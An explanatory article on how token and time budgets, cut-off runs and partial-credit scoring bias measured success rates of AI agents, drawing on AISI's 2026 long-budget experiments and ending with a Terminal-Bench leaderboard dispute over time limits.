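# Cut-off agent runs and partial-credit scores: how they bias evaluations of AI agents

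## Runs, budgets and scores

An AI agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools to complete a task. It may edit the files of a software project, type commands into a terminal or click through a web browser. Developers, buyers and governments want to know how well agents work, so evaluators build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of checking each result. Some of these tasks take a skilled person hours, and an agent could keep working on one almost indefinitely. Evaluators therefore set a limit, stop the agent when it reaches that limit, and score whatever it has produced. Whether this score misleads, and in which direction, depends on a few definitions.

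A run, also called a trial, trajectory, rollout or episode, is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first action to the stop. At each step of a run, the model reads the conversation so far and chooses an action, such as a command, and the result is added to the conversation. The scaffold is the program that runs this loop and supplies the prompts, tools, memory and limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, points out that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and the scaffold together. The guide also separates the record of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Since a model's output varies between attempts, evaluators often run each task several times and average the results.

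### Budgets

The budget is the most steps, tokens, time or money that a run may use. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.) Inspect, the AI evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), can limit all four. The examples in UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, a page of the Inspect manual, include limits of 300 steps, about 500,000 tokens, 15 minutes and two dollars.

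Step, time, money and token budgets limit different things. A step budget doesn't limit how much the model writes at each step. A time budget favours models whose servers answer quickly, though Inspect has a separate limit on working time, which excludes time spent waiting for a busy server. The amount of work a money budget buys changes with prices. Token use grows faster than the number of steps, because the model rereads the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, the model reads 2,000 tokens at step 1 and 200,000 at step 100, for a total of about 10 million. Twice as many steps would use roughly four times as many tokens, unless the scaffold shortens the conversation along the way. Evaluators can avoid this by counting only the tokens that the model writes, but then the same token budget may allow very different amounts of work in two papers.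 In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) converted limits that other evaluators had published in steps or hours into tokens. They looked up how many tokens agents in their own runs had used by the time the published limit would have stopped them.

According to the manual for Inspect, evaluators need budgets because a model can get stuck on a task it has no realistic prospect of solving, and a command can hang forever. *RestoreBench* (2026), a test in which agents try to repair failed power-flow calculations for an electricity grid, allows an agent at most ten repair actions and 2,400 seconds, to keep running time and model costs from becoming prohibitive. A shared budget also gives competing agents the same limit, at least in the unit the evaluator chose.

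### How runs end

A run ends when the agent solves the task, submits a wrong answer, or gives up, or when the budget runs out first. In the last case the scaffold stops the agent, and the result is called a cut-off or truncated run. Cut-off runs need separate treatment because the evaluator ends them rather than the agent.

Servers can fail and test environments can crash during a run, and evaluators disagree about how to treat the affected runs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, leaves most of these runs out of its analysis of failures and keeps only passes, completed wrong answers and time-outs. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, counts a crashed run as a failure.

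Evaluators also disagree on how to score a cut-off run. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, gives zero to a run that times out. Terminal-Bench's checking program grades whatever state the agent left behind, so a run can time out and still pass. Inspect also scores whatever the agent has done by the cut-off, though according to its manual such runs are nearly always marked "incorrect". In the later example, a cut-off run is one that ran out of budget before solving the task.

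### Scores and the success curve

A binary score is 1 if the agent solves the whole task and 0 otherwise. Partial credit is a score between 0 and 1 based on checkpoints, which are intermediate results that an evaluator can verify. Suppose an agent must move a website to a new server, and its budget runs out after it has copied the files and restored the database but before it has switched the address over. Its binary score is 0, but its partial credit is two thirds if the three steps are equally weighted checkpoints. Other benchmarks weight checkpoints differently.

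Both kinds of score describe a single budget. A success curve covers many: it is the share of runs that have succeeded, plotted against the budget used. For N runs,

S(B) = (number of runs in which the agent solved the task using at most B) / N.

The curve never falls as B grows. If the log shows how many tokens each successful run had used when it succeeded, one set of runs under a large budget is enough to compute S(B) for every smaller budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulates lower token limits from existing runs in this way.

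The shortcut works only if changing the limit doesn't change what the model writes before reaching it. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) state this condition in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* for language models answering mathematics questions. It is a reasonable assumption if the model has no information about the limit. But an agent whose prompt mentions the budget, or that can see a countdown, may skip its checks and submit early. In that case, its runs with a limit of 2 million tokens are poor evidence of what it would do with 500,000.

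The curve stops at the largest budget. This is called right-censoring, which means the observer knows only that an event had not happened by the time observation stopped. The term comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes until something happens. If a patient is alive when a five-year trial closes, the trial's data show only that the patient survived for more than five years. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) applies the idea to agents. Let T be the number of interactions an agent needs to solve a task, with T infinite if it never would, and let C be the cap. The evaluator observes T if T is at most C, and otherwise learns only that T is greater than C. The data therefore don't distinguish an agent that was one command away from success from one that would never have solved the task.

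Jiang and colleagues give a small example of this, using single answers rather than agent runs. They asked Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, several times to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. One response reached the right answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic mistake, rejected 97 and ended on 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third was still testing primes smaller than 97 when it hit the cap of 4,096 tokens, so we can't know whether it would have accepted 97 or made a mistake at the same point.

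### One hundred runs

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each, with a budget of 2 million tokens per run. It solves 40 and submits a wrong answer on 35. The other 25 runs are cut off.

If the evaluator counts the cut-off runs as failures, the score is 40%. That is a correct and unbiased measure of what the agent does within 2 million tokens. A company that will pay for at most 2 million tokens per task can expect the agent to complete about 40 such tasks in 100, and it doesn't matter to the company that some of the others were nearly finished. *Evaluating Budgeted Context Projection with Unexecuted Companion Runs* (2026) likewise treats a run that hits its cap as a known failure on the stated endpoint, and a run that nobody started as an unknown.

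Reading the 40% as a measure of what the agent can do, with no budget specified, treats 25 unknown outcomes as failures. McFadyen and colleagues object to single-budget scores for this reason, since a failure may mean only that the model ran out of budget. The error can only make the score too low, because a larger budget might turn some of the 25 into successes but cannot undo any of the 40.

SpatialBench counts missing runs as failures and calls this rule "conservative". The rule is conservative for somebody deciding whether to buy an agent. But for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, overrating the agent would be the more cautious error, and this rule underrates it.

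The other obvious option is to discard the cut-off runs and score the rest, which gives 40 out of 75, or 53%. This amounts to guessing that the 25 cut-off runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the 75 that finished, which adds about 13 successes that nobody observed.

Based on the counts alone, the share of tasks the agent could solve with more budget lies between 40%, if none of the 25 cut-off runs would have succeeded, and 65%, if all of them would have. Reporting either 40% or 53% means choosing a point in that range. Like the success curve, the range assumes that the agent would behave the same way if it knew it had more budget. If it would behave differently, some of the 35 wrong answers might have come out right, and the share could exceed 65%.

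Partial credit does not solve this problem either. If the wrong runs earned 0.4 on average and the cut-off runs 0.6, the mean score over all 100 runs is 0.69, which is higher than the largest share of tasks the agent could solve with any budget. Mean partial credit measures progress, so a reader who takes it for a success rate will overrate the agent.

### When discarding goes wrong

The 53% estimate assumes that cut-off runs would have succeeded as often as finished ones. Usually they wouldn't, because hard tasks take longer and run out of budget more often. For example, the 100 tasks might be 50 easy and 50 hard. On the easy tasks every run finishes, with 35 solved and 15 wrong. On the hard ones the agent solves 5, gets 20 wrong and runs out of budget on 25. The totals are the same as before, but only one in five of the finished hard runs succeeded. At that rate, the 25 cut-off runs would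 add 5 successes and bring the total to 45%. Discarding the cut-off runs gives an estimate 8 points higher because most of the finished runs were on easy tasks, while all the cut-off runs were on hard ones.

It could also be too low. If the agent is careless when it answers quickly and runs longer when it checks its work, the cut-off runs might have done better than the finished ones if allowed to continue, and the true figure would be nearer 65%. The direction of the error depends on how the cut-off runs would have ended, which is unknown.

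Jiang and colleagues point out that accuracy among finished responses is calculated over a set of responses that changes with the budget. At any budget, each run is right, wrong or unfinished, so the three shares add up to one. Here is the imaginary agent again, with results from the same log at two smaller budgets added.

| Budget (tokens) | Solved | Wrong | Unfinished | Solved, of all runs | Solved, of finished runs | Possible with more budget |
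|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 15 | 5 | 80 | 15% | 75% | 15–95% |
| 1 million | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30% | 60% | 30–80% |
| 2 million | 40 | 35 | 25 | 40% | 53% | 40–65% |

As the budget increases down the table, the agent solves more tasks, but its accuracy among finished runs falls from 75% to 53%. An evaluator who discarded unfinished runs would conclude that extra budget makes this agent worse.

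Survival analysis has methods for censored data, but they require the censoring to be non-informative. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for medical researchers, explains that patients who drop out at a given time must be as likely to have a later event as those who remain. For agents, *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) requires that, given the task, whatever stops the run is independent of when its outcome would have become settled. A budget fixed in advance meets this requirement, but a monitor that halts a run because it looks likely to fail does not.

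Discarding cut-off runs isn't safe even when the budget is fixed in advance. Fixing it in advance justifies methods that count a cut-off run until the moment of the cut and compare it with other runs still going at that moment. Discarding the run in effect treats it like the runs that have already finished, which are the short ones. If all 100 runs share one cap, no runs are still going after 2 million tokens, so the rest of the curve can't be estimated without further assumptions. Narrowing the 40–65% range then requires letting some of the cut-off runs continue.

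### Why a wrong answer is not a cut-off

The agent might also have solved the 35 tasks with wrong submissions if it had been given more time. But if those submissions were treated as censored too, the range would be 40% to 100%, and the evaluation would provide almost no information about the agent's limits.

Unlike a cut-off, a wrong submission ends the run with budget left over. Extra tokens would not have changed the result, because the agent had already stopped. Medical statisticians call such an event a competing risk. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* describes this as an event that rules out the one under study, as when a patient in a heart trial dies of cancer. Giving up is also a competing risk.

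Treating competing events as censored produces estimates that are too high. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard tool of survival analysis, calculates the chance of the event at each moment among the runs still under observation, then chains these chances together. If the 35 wrong submissions among the 100 runs are marked as censored and all came before the first success, the method drops them. That leaves 40 successes among 65 runs and gives a 62% chance of success within 2 million tokens, although the agent solved only 40 of the 100 tasks. *Competing risks and the clinical community*, a review of medical studies, warns of this overestimate when researchers read Kaplan–Meier figures as actual risks. The 62% could only describe an agent that was unable to submit wrong answers but otherwise unchanged, and *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* describes the independence assumption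 behind such figures as untestable.

This assumes that a wrong submission ends the run, which is the evaluator's choice. McFadyen and colleagues let an agent submit up to 999 times per run, and in one version of their set-up they tell it after each attempt whether the answer was correct. Under that rule, an agent can keep working after a wrong answer. Many of the 35 would then have either succeeded or reached the budget limit, and the 65% ceiling would no longer apply.

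## Raising the token limit: the AI Security Institute's experiments

The counts from the hundred imaginary runs left the agent's ability somewhere between 40% and 65%, and only longer runs could have narrowed that range. In 2026 a team at AISI gave some of the strongest models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow on real benchmarks and measured how many more tasks they solved. McFadyen and colleagues published the main results in June. AISI's July blog post, *More compute, more capability*, added estimates of how a token cap changes the measured pace of progress in hacking.

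### The set-up

The main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. All six ran in the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks. One was Terminal-Bench 2.0. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents make changes to real software projects. In FrontierMath, they answer very hard mathematics problems and can run code. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many academic fields. HealthBench contains medical conversations, and a grading model marks the agent's replies against criteria that physicians wrote. Agents had no tools on the last two benchmarks. The team used at most 100 tasks from each benchmark, so its scores aren't comparable with published ones.

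It also reused AISI's existing data on two cybersecurity benchmarks. Ten models had attempted the first, a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks in which the agent must break into a system to find hidden text. Five had attempted the second, The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network.

The caps were 5 million tokens per run on Humanity's Last Exam, 10 million on Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath and HealthBench, 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. Everything the model reads and writes counts toward the cap. A run that long overflows the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. So whenever the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model, a technique called compaction.

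The team tested its rule of up to 999 submissions per run in two conditions, running every task five times in each. Without feedback, the agent received the same neutral acknowledgement after every submission, and the run continued. With "oracle" feedback, the agent learned whether its answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first correct answer. To stop agents from repeating the same submission, a small language model compared the submissions and ended the run once it judged three or more in a row to be equivalent. On all five main benchmarks, this repetition check ended more runs than the token cap did.

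### Success curves and plateaus

The team drew a success curve for each model, benchmark and feedback condition. It is the S(B) of the previous section, with a sum of scores in place of the count of solved runs:

S(t) = (sum of sᵢ over all runs with κᵢ ≤ t) / N,

where sᵢ is the final score of run i (1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise, or the best submission's score on HealthBench) and κᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. To decide whether a curve had flattened, the team compared the score y at the cap with the score at half the cap:

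g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

Dividing the gain from the last doubling of tokens by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) gives g, the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. The curve counts as having reached a plateau if g is below 1 percentage point. A model that goes from 60% at 5 million tokens to 61% at 10 million has g = 3.3 percentage points, so it is still improving by this rule.

One point per tenfold increase is a very low threshold. With 100 tasks and five runs each, each curve is based on 500 runs. One run that first succeeds during the last doubling adds 0.2 points, which gives g = 0.66 and a plateau. Two such runs give 1.3 and "continued growth". On FrontierMath, which had only 12 tasks, a single late success among 60 runs is enough to rule out a plateau. All six models on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the cap. That is too consistent to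 be luck, but the rule alone doesn't establish that any of them was improving by much. The paper calls the rule a descriptive convention, and it should be treated only as that.

Curves can also flatten for reasons that have little to do with ability. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 68.7% of runs ended in a correct answer, the repetition guard ended 31.0%, and only 0.3% reached the cap of 30 million tokens. Almost no runs were still going near the cap, so the curve could hardly rise there. The guard also violates the assumption that censoring is unrelated to a run's chance of success, because it stops runs that look stuck. An agent that repeated itself three times might have had a new idea on the tenth attempt, but these curves can't show that.

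In other experiments, agents kept improving over a wide range of token budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tracked four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Every system kept producing better solutions throughout that range, but the gain per tenfold increase in tokens rose to a peak and then shrank. In earlier tests on cyber tasks, AISI found that success rose by about the same absolute amount each time the token budget doubled, though it cautioned that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely.

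The June paper takes its results for smaller budgets from its long runs, which works only if the limit doesn't change what agents do before they reach it. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) offers a small test of this, with agents building circuit simulations. On two tasks, the agents passed 1 of 8 runs with a cap of 115,000 output tokens. In a control batch, the task text still gave the limit as 115,000 but the real limit was 230,000, and all 4 runs passed. The stated limit was the same, so the extra tokens made the difference. Showing agents a running count of tokens used and remaining had no significant effect on two construction tasks (12 of 16 runs passed with it and 14 of 24 without). The samples are very small and cover one kind of work, but they give some support for using one set of runs to get results for many budgets.

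### Gains over published budgets

The team first collected 61 published sources, including papers, leaderboards and developers' own reports, to find out what budgets are usual before working out what those budgets miss. Of these sources, 42 gave no token budget and 47 gave no time limit, so readers of most published scores can't tell where the agents had to stop.

Two of the benchmarks set limits in other units, which the team converted into tokens. Evaluators on SWE-Bench Pro allow between 50 and 250 steps, or about 473,000 to 16 million tokens. Five times as many steps used 34 times as many tokens because the agent rereads its earlier work at each step. Terminal-Bench gives each task its own time limit, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, which came to between 932,000 and 7.3 million tokens. Where the published budgets form a range, the team measured the gain from the highest budget.

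| Benchmark | Published budget (tokens) | AISI's cap | Cap as a multiple of the highest published budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 932,000–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 | +1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 473,000–16 million | 30 million | 1.9 | +0.3 ± 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10 | +11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 | +11.9 ± 10.4 |
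| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 | +0.3 ± 0.4 |

The gains are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions. They aren't directly comparable across benchmarks, because the software benchmarks received less than twice their highest published token budget, while Humanity's Last Exam received 78 times its own. Scores didn't improve on HealthBench despite a very large increase in tokens. They improved on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam with large increases, and slightly on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro with small ones.

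In AISI's July post, by contrast, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the software benchmarks Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The two publications don't contradict each other, since they start from different budgets. On Terminal-Bench, performance apparently rose steeply between 1 million and 7 million tokens and very little between 7 million and 10 million.

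The units probably differ as well. The post doesn't specify whether "25%" means percentage points or a relative increase, but its figure of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, for budgets up to 5 million tokens, suggests a relative increase. In the June paper, the exam score rises by 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. Since a success curve never falls, the rise from 1 million to 5 million can't be larger than that, so 22% can hardly mean 22 points unless the post averaged over different models. A relative increase of 22% would be a rise from about 34% to 42%, which is within the 11.9 points. The software scores at the caps average about two thirds, so a relative gain of 25% would be about 13 points.

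For Terminal-Bench, the lower starting budget seems closer to normal. The budget of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the 3.3-hour limit, which only the longest tasks get, while the median limit is 15 minutes. An agent on a typical task therefore stops much closer to 1 million tokens, and the gain of 1.3 points applies to a starting budget that most published runs never had. For SWE-Bench Pro, the normal budget depends on the source of the score. A score from a 50-step run leaves out far more of the gain from a larger budget than one from a 250-step run, so readers need to check which limit was used.

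METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, offers a sensible rule for such cases. If the score hardly changes with spending, a single score at some reasonable level of spending is fine, but if the score keeps rising, the metric has to account for spending. However, nobody knows which case applies until somebody has paid for the long runs.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

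A newer model might score higher because it solves tasks that no earlier model could, because it solves the same tasks more consistently, or because it solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately, as reach, reliability and efficiency. A model "unlocks" a task if it solves it in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reach is the share of tasks a model unlocks, reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the unlocked tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens it takes to solve them.

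Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excluded The Last Ones, a benchmark with a single task. For a task of average difficulty, the fitted increase from the oldest to the newest model was 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag tasks and 25 on Terminal-Bench, but under 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

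Token efficiency improved less consistently. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest, or about 40% as many counting only tasks that every model unlocked. On Terminal-Bench, it needed about a third fewer. Efficiency did not change significantly on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

Newer models can lose more to a token cap even though they are more efficient, because they can also solve harder tasks that need more tokens than the cap allows. Suppose an old model can solve 30 tasks, using at most 1 million tokens on each. Its successor solves the same 30 with half the tokens, plus 20 harder tasks that need 5 million each. Under a cap of 2 million tokens, both models score 30, and the evaluation misses all 20 of the additional tasks the newer model can solve.

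The data fit this pattern on only some benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues measured how many points a model gained per tenfold increase in tokens, starting from the budget at which it first solved more than 5% of tasks. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the gain correlated closely with release date (a rank correlation of 0.94 over ten models). On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench the correlation was 0.60, but with only six models, a random ordering would give a correlation that high about 7% of the time. On SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench there was little or no trend. According to AISI's post, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

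*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is evidence against the general claim that newer models get more out of each extra token. In its data, scores rise over time at every budget and the largest useful budget grows, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend. If the useful range keeps growing, a fixed cap will still cut off more of it with each generation, even if the gain per token never changes.

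### Time horizons under two caps

The July post applies this to a popular measure of progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes with a stated probability. AISI uses an 80% probability and its capture-the-flag suite. For each model, it fitted a curve of success against human time, counting only what the model achieved within a given token cap, then repeated this with a larger cap.

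The best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

AISI had previously estimated, using the 2.5 million cap, that horizons on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Raising the cap to 50 million tokens also made the trend line for models released over the past year about 60% steeper. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. The extra tokens did little for older models, which solved mainly short tasks that fit under either cap. Newer models had been running into the lower cap, so it understated their improvement over older ones.

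Longer tasks run out of tokens first because they need more of them. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks, and for each one found the cheapest successful run by any model. The number of tokens in that run grew as a power of the human time:

tokens ≈ a · hᵇ,

where h is the time a skilled person needs, a is the cost of a one-hour task and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens, and if b is 0.7 it needs five times as many.

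To see which tasks a cap removes, suppose a successful run on a one-hour task takes at least 2 million tokens, which is consistent with AISI's remark that an hour-long task takes millions.

| Human time | Tokens needed if b = 1 | Tokens needed if b = 0.7 | Smallest of three caps that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.5 million | 0.8 million | 2.5 million |
| 1 hour | 2 million | 2 million | 2.5 million |
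| 4 hours | 8 million | 5.3 million | 10 million |
| 20 hours | 40 million | 16 million | 50 million |
| 40 hours | 80 million | 26 million | 50 million if b = 0.7, none if b = 1 |

Under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, no agent, however capable, can finish a task longer than about an hour and twenty minutes, though agents still get a full attempt at shorter ones. Scores on a benchmark made up mostly of short tasks would therefore hardly change with the cap, while scores on one made up of day-long tasks would be zero. The table can be compared with one real case, The Last Ones, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens, which falls between the two figures in the table's 20-hour row.

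When AISI raised the token cap twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, the models' horizon grew sevenfold. If running out of tokens were the only obstacle, the power law would predict at least twentyfold growth. So by 50 million tokens the models must often have been failing for other reasons, such as mistakes they never recovered from.

The power law itself calls for some caution. AISI illustrates it with round numbers: thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for week-long work. These can't all fit a power law with an exponent of 1 or less, because an hour-long task would then need at most 60 times the tokens of a one-minute task, far short of the thousandfold increase from thousands to millions. The round numbers are best read as orders of magnitude and the exponent as the measurement.

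The exponent may also be too low. The points include only tasks that some agent solved, so a long task that would have needed 500 million tokens can't appear among the runs that stopped at 50 million. The long tasks that do appear are the ones that needed relatively few tokens, which flattens the line. AISI acknowledges that the scatter around the trend is large and that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. In July 2026 it listed the paper with the full analysis as forthcoming.

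If something like this relationship holds, evaluators could save money by setting each task's budget according to its length. AISI is also looking for ways to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs. Lotan and colleagues address a related problem, using the results of earlier tasks to decide how long to run the agent on each new one. Jiang and colleagues estimate the chances that a response to a given question will be right, wrong or unfinished at a given budget. But any forecast beyond the largest budget tested assumes that the curve keeps its shape, and on FrontierMath the shape varied between models. The two oldest models' scores flattened early, while those of most later models kept rising.

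### When any correct answer counts

AISI argues that fixed budgets understate what agents can do, but its own scoring arguably overstates it, because a run counts as solved if any of its submissions was correct. In the condition without feedback, an agent might submit six different answers, one of them right, without learning which. A user who received all six would have to pick one.

Counting the best submission instead of the first raised scores by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.4 on Terminal-Bench. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the no-feedback runs by the first or last submission instead of the best, success fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where agents often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. It didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents that found a correct fix kept it. A small pilot suggested that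 a language model could pick the right answer out of several often enough to recover much of the difference on some benchmarks, which would weaken the objection if the result holds up.

I would discount the gain on Humanity's Last Exam most heavily as evidence of what longer work achieves. The agents had no tools, and the team limited each model call to 16,000 reasoning tokens, so a first answer will normally have come well before the published budget of 64,000. Most of the gain beyond that budget must have come from repeated attempts. The gain was 15.5 points when agents were told which attempts were wrong and 8.3 points when they were not. The 11.9 in the table is the average of the two and doesn't describe any situation a user would be in.

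Oracle feedback is much easier to defend for hacking, because an attacker can see whether an attack worked and try again if it didn't. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of software with good tests. McFadyen and colleagues draw this distinction themselves and recommend that evaluators report the feedback rule and justify it by the setting they want to describe. This objection therefore applies least to the cyber results, which would matter most to a government.

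FrontierMath has a different weakness, its small sample of twelve tasks. Solving one extra task in every run raises a score by 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points is equivalent to about one and a half extra tasks. The tasks come from the public part of the benchmark, and the paper acknowledges that newer models may have seen some of them in training.

The grading models are a smaller concern, except on HealthBench. Two stronger models regraded a sample of submissions from Humanity's Last Exam. The original grader had accepted 1 wrong answer out of 2,186 and rejected 22 correct ones out of 184, so its errors made agents look slightly worse. On HealthBench, the original grader's scores were typically off by about 0.24 on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. The paper argues that errors in both directions cancel out. They would in an average, but a run's score is that of its best submission,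 and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

### Where extra tokens buy nothing

All six models reached their plateau on HealthBench within the published limit of 16,000 tokens. The simplest explanation is that a medical reply depends on what the model already knows, and the model has nothing in the environment to check it against. According to AISI's post, more tokens help most where an agent can test its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit, and help little where feedback is weak or missing.

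*Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested this more directly on 15 hard coding tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, using much smaller budgets. An agent that could run its code, read the errors and try again solved 57.8% of the tasks with 1,000 tokens, 93.3% with 5,000 and nearly all of them with 20,000. Generating several independent solutions and keeping the best solved 80.0% with 1,000 tokens and 77.8% with 5,000, a difference within the noise. An evaluator who tested only the 1,000-token budget would have picked the wrong method. The difference is large, although it comes from only 15 tasks.

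More tokens can also make answers worse. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared short and long answers to questions about images. On RealWorldQA, and often on HallusionBench, which tests whether models describe things that aren't there, a larger token budget brought no improvement or made the answers worse. AISI's success curves couldn't have detected this effect, because a run keeps its credit once it has produced a correct answer. If the agent later replaces that answer with a wrong one, the curve stays flat, while a score based on the last answer would fall. A flat stretch may therefore hide a decline in the final answers that users would get.

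A flat curve may also mean that the agents used the tokens badly. McFadyen and colleagues calculated how agents would score if they divided the same total budget among ten separate runs and got credit if any run succeeded. The average rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, with scores converted to pass or fail, and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro gained less than 3 points, and some of the newest models in the study did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. The HealthBench gain partly reflects noisy grading, since ten attempts give the grader ten chances to pass a bad answer by mistake. Even so, the cap on a single run is only one of the limits an evaluator sets, and raising it won't show what an agent could achieve with fresh attempts.

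### Measuring how much a cap matters

Most evaluators can't afford runs of 50 million tokens. They can at least check whether the cap they used affected their results. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, present a simple audit as part of Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method that tests each language model on questions it passes about half the time. The audit covers single conversations rather than agent runs, but the arithmetic carries over. For every model and type of question, they multiply two numbers:

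effect of the cap ≈ |r × Δ|,

where r is the share of responses that hit the token limit and Δ is the pass rate of those responses minus the pass rate of the rest. They flag any result of 0.04 or more, on the ground that a smaller shift would disappear in the noise of their measurements.

Wang and colleagues calibrated the test on nine models and four types of question, and 35 of the 36 results were below 0.04. The exception came from a model that sometimes produced endless strings of garbled characters, which a higher limit wouldn't have fixed. In a separate group of five models, eight of the 20 results were above the threshold at first. After the researchers raised the limits for two reasoning models, fixed a fault in one of the graders and repeated some runs, three were still above it. The largest was for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on following detailed instructions. It hit the limit in 48.5%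 of its responses, and those passed 45 percentage points less often than the others, which gives an effect of 0.218. Its score for following instructions is probably about 22 points too low.

The error can be larger than the product, which Wang and colleagues describe as a conservative upper limit. For the hundred imaginary runs, the audit multiplies 25% by a gap of 53 points and gets 13 points, which is the difference between counting the cut-off runs as failures and discarding them. That correction would be right if cut-off responses, once finished, passed as often as the rest, but the worst case is 25 points. In one of the 35 results that passed the audit, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B hit the limit in 14.0% of its responses to harmful requests, but the gap was only 12 points, so the product is under 0.02. If finishing those responses had changed their verdicts, the pass rate could have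 moved by at least 7 points in one direction or the other.

The share of cut-off responses is, by itself, an upper bound on how much cut-offs can change the score. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for checking whether a model does better on a benchmark's public questions than on fresh versions of them, uses the share this way. Some answers had hit the token limit, and when the study discarded the affected questions, one model's estimated advantage on public questions went from +0.015 to −0.008. The study then repeated the test with a larger limit and accepted a rerun only if at most 1% of the answers were still cut off. One model failed this requirement, with 12 of 600 answers (2%) cut off.

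Both checks indicate that AISI's cap of 10 million tokens still lowered its Terminal-Bench scores, even though it was about ten times what a typical Terminal-Bench task normally gets. With feedback, 13.2% of the Terminal-Bench runs reached the cap without a correct answer, and about 76% of the other runs succeeded. The product of these two rates is 0.10, well above the threshold that Wang and colleagues use. The product is 0.03 for FrontierMath, 0.02 for Humanity's Last Exam and almost zero for SWE-Bench Pro. The average Terminal-Bench score with feedback was 65.8%, and letting every cut-off run finish could have raised it to 79% at most.

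## Time limits and model speed on Terminal-Bench

AISI's token caps stopped every model after the same number of tokens, however long the model took to produce them. Terminal-Bench limits time instead, so a model's score depends partly on the servers it runs on.

### Where the limits come from

In Terminal-Bench 2.0, contributors set the time, memory and processor limits for their own tasks. According to *Benchmarks as Software*, they based these limits on their own resource use. This is a reasonable way to estimate how long a task takes, but it ignores how fast a particular model generates text. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that entrants to the official leaderboard must run each task five times and may not change the limits.

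In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted results that seemed to put its agent, OB-1, in first place. The company had allowed 30 minutes for every task, while most tasks had a limit of 5 minutes. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) compares this to giving one student more time in an exam. OB-1 regained first place after its developers resubmitted with the proper limits, but Terminal-Bench later removed it because its program contained encrypted solutions. The second score is therefore poor evidence of whether the extra time mattered.

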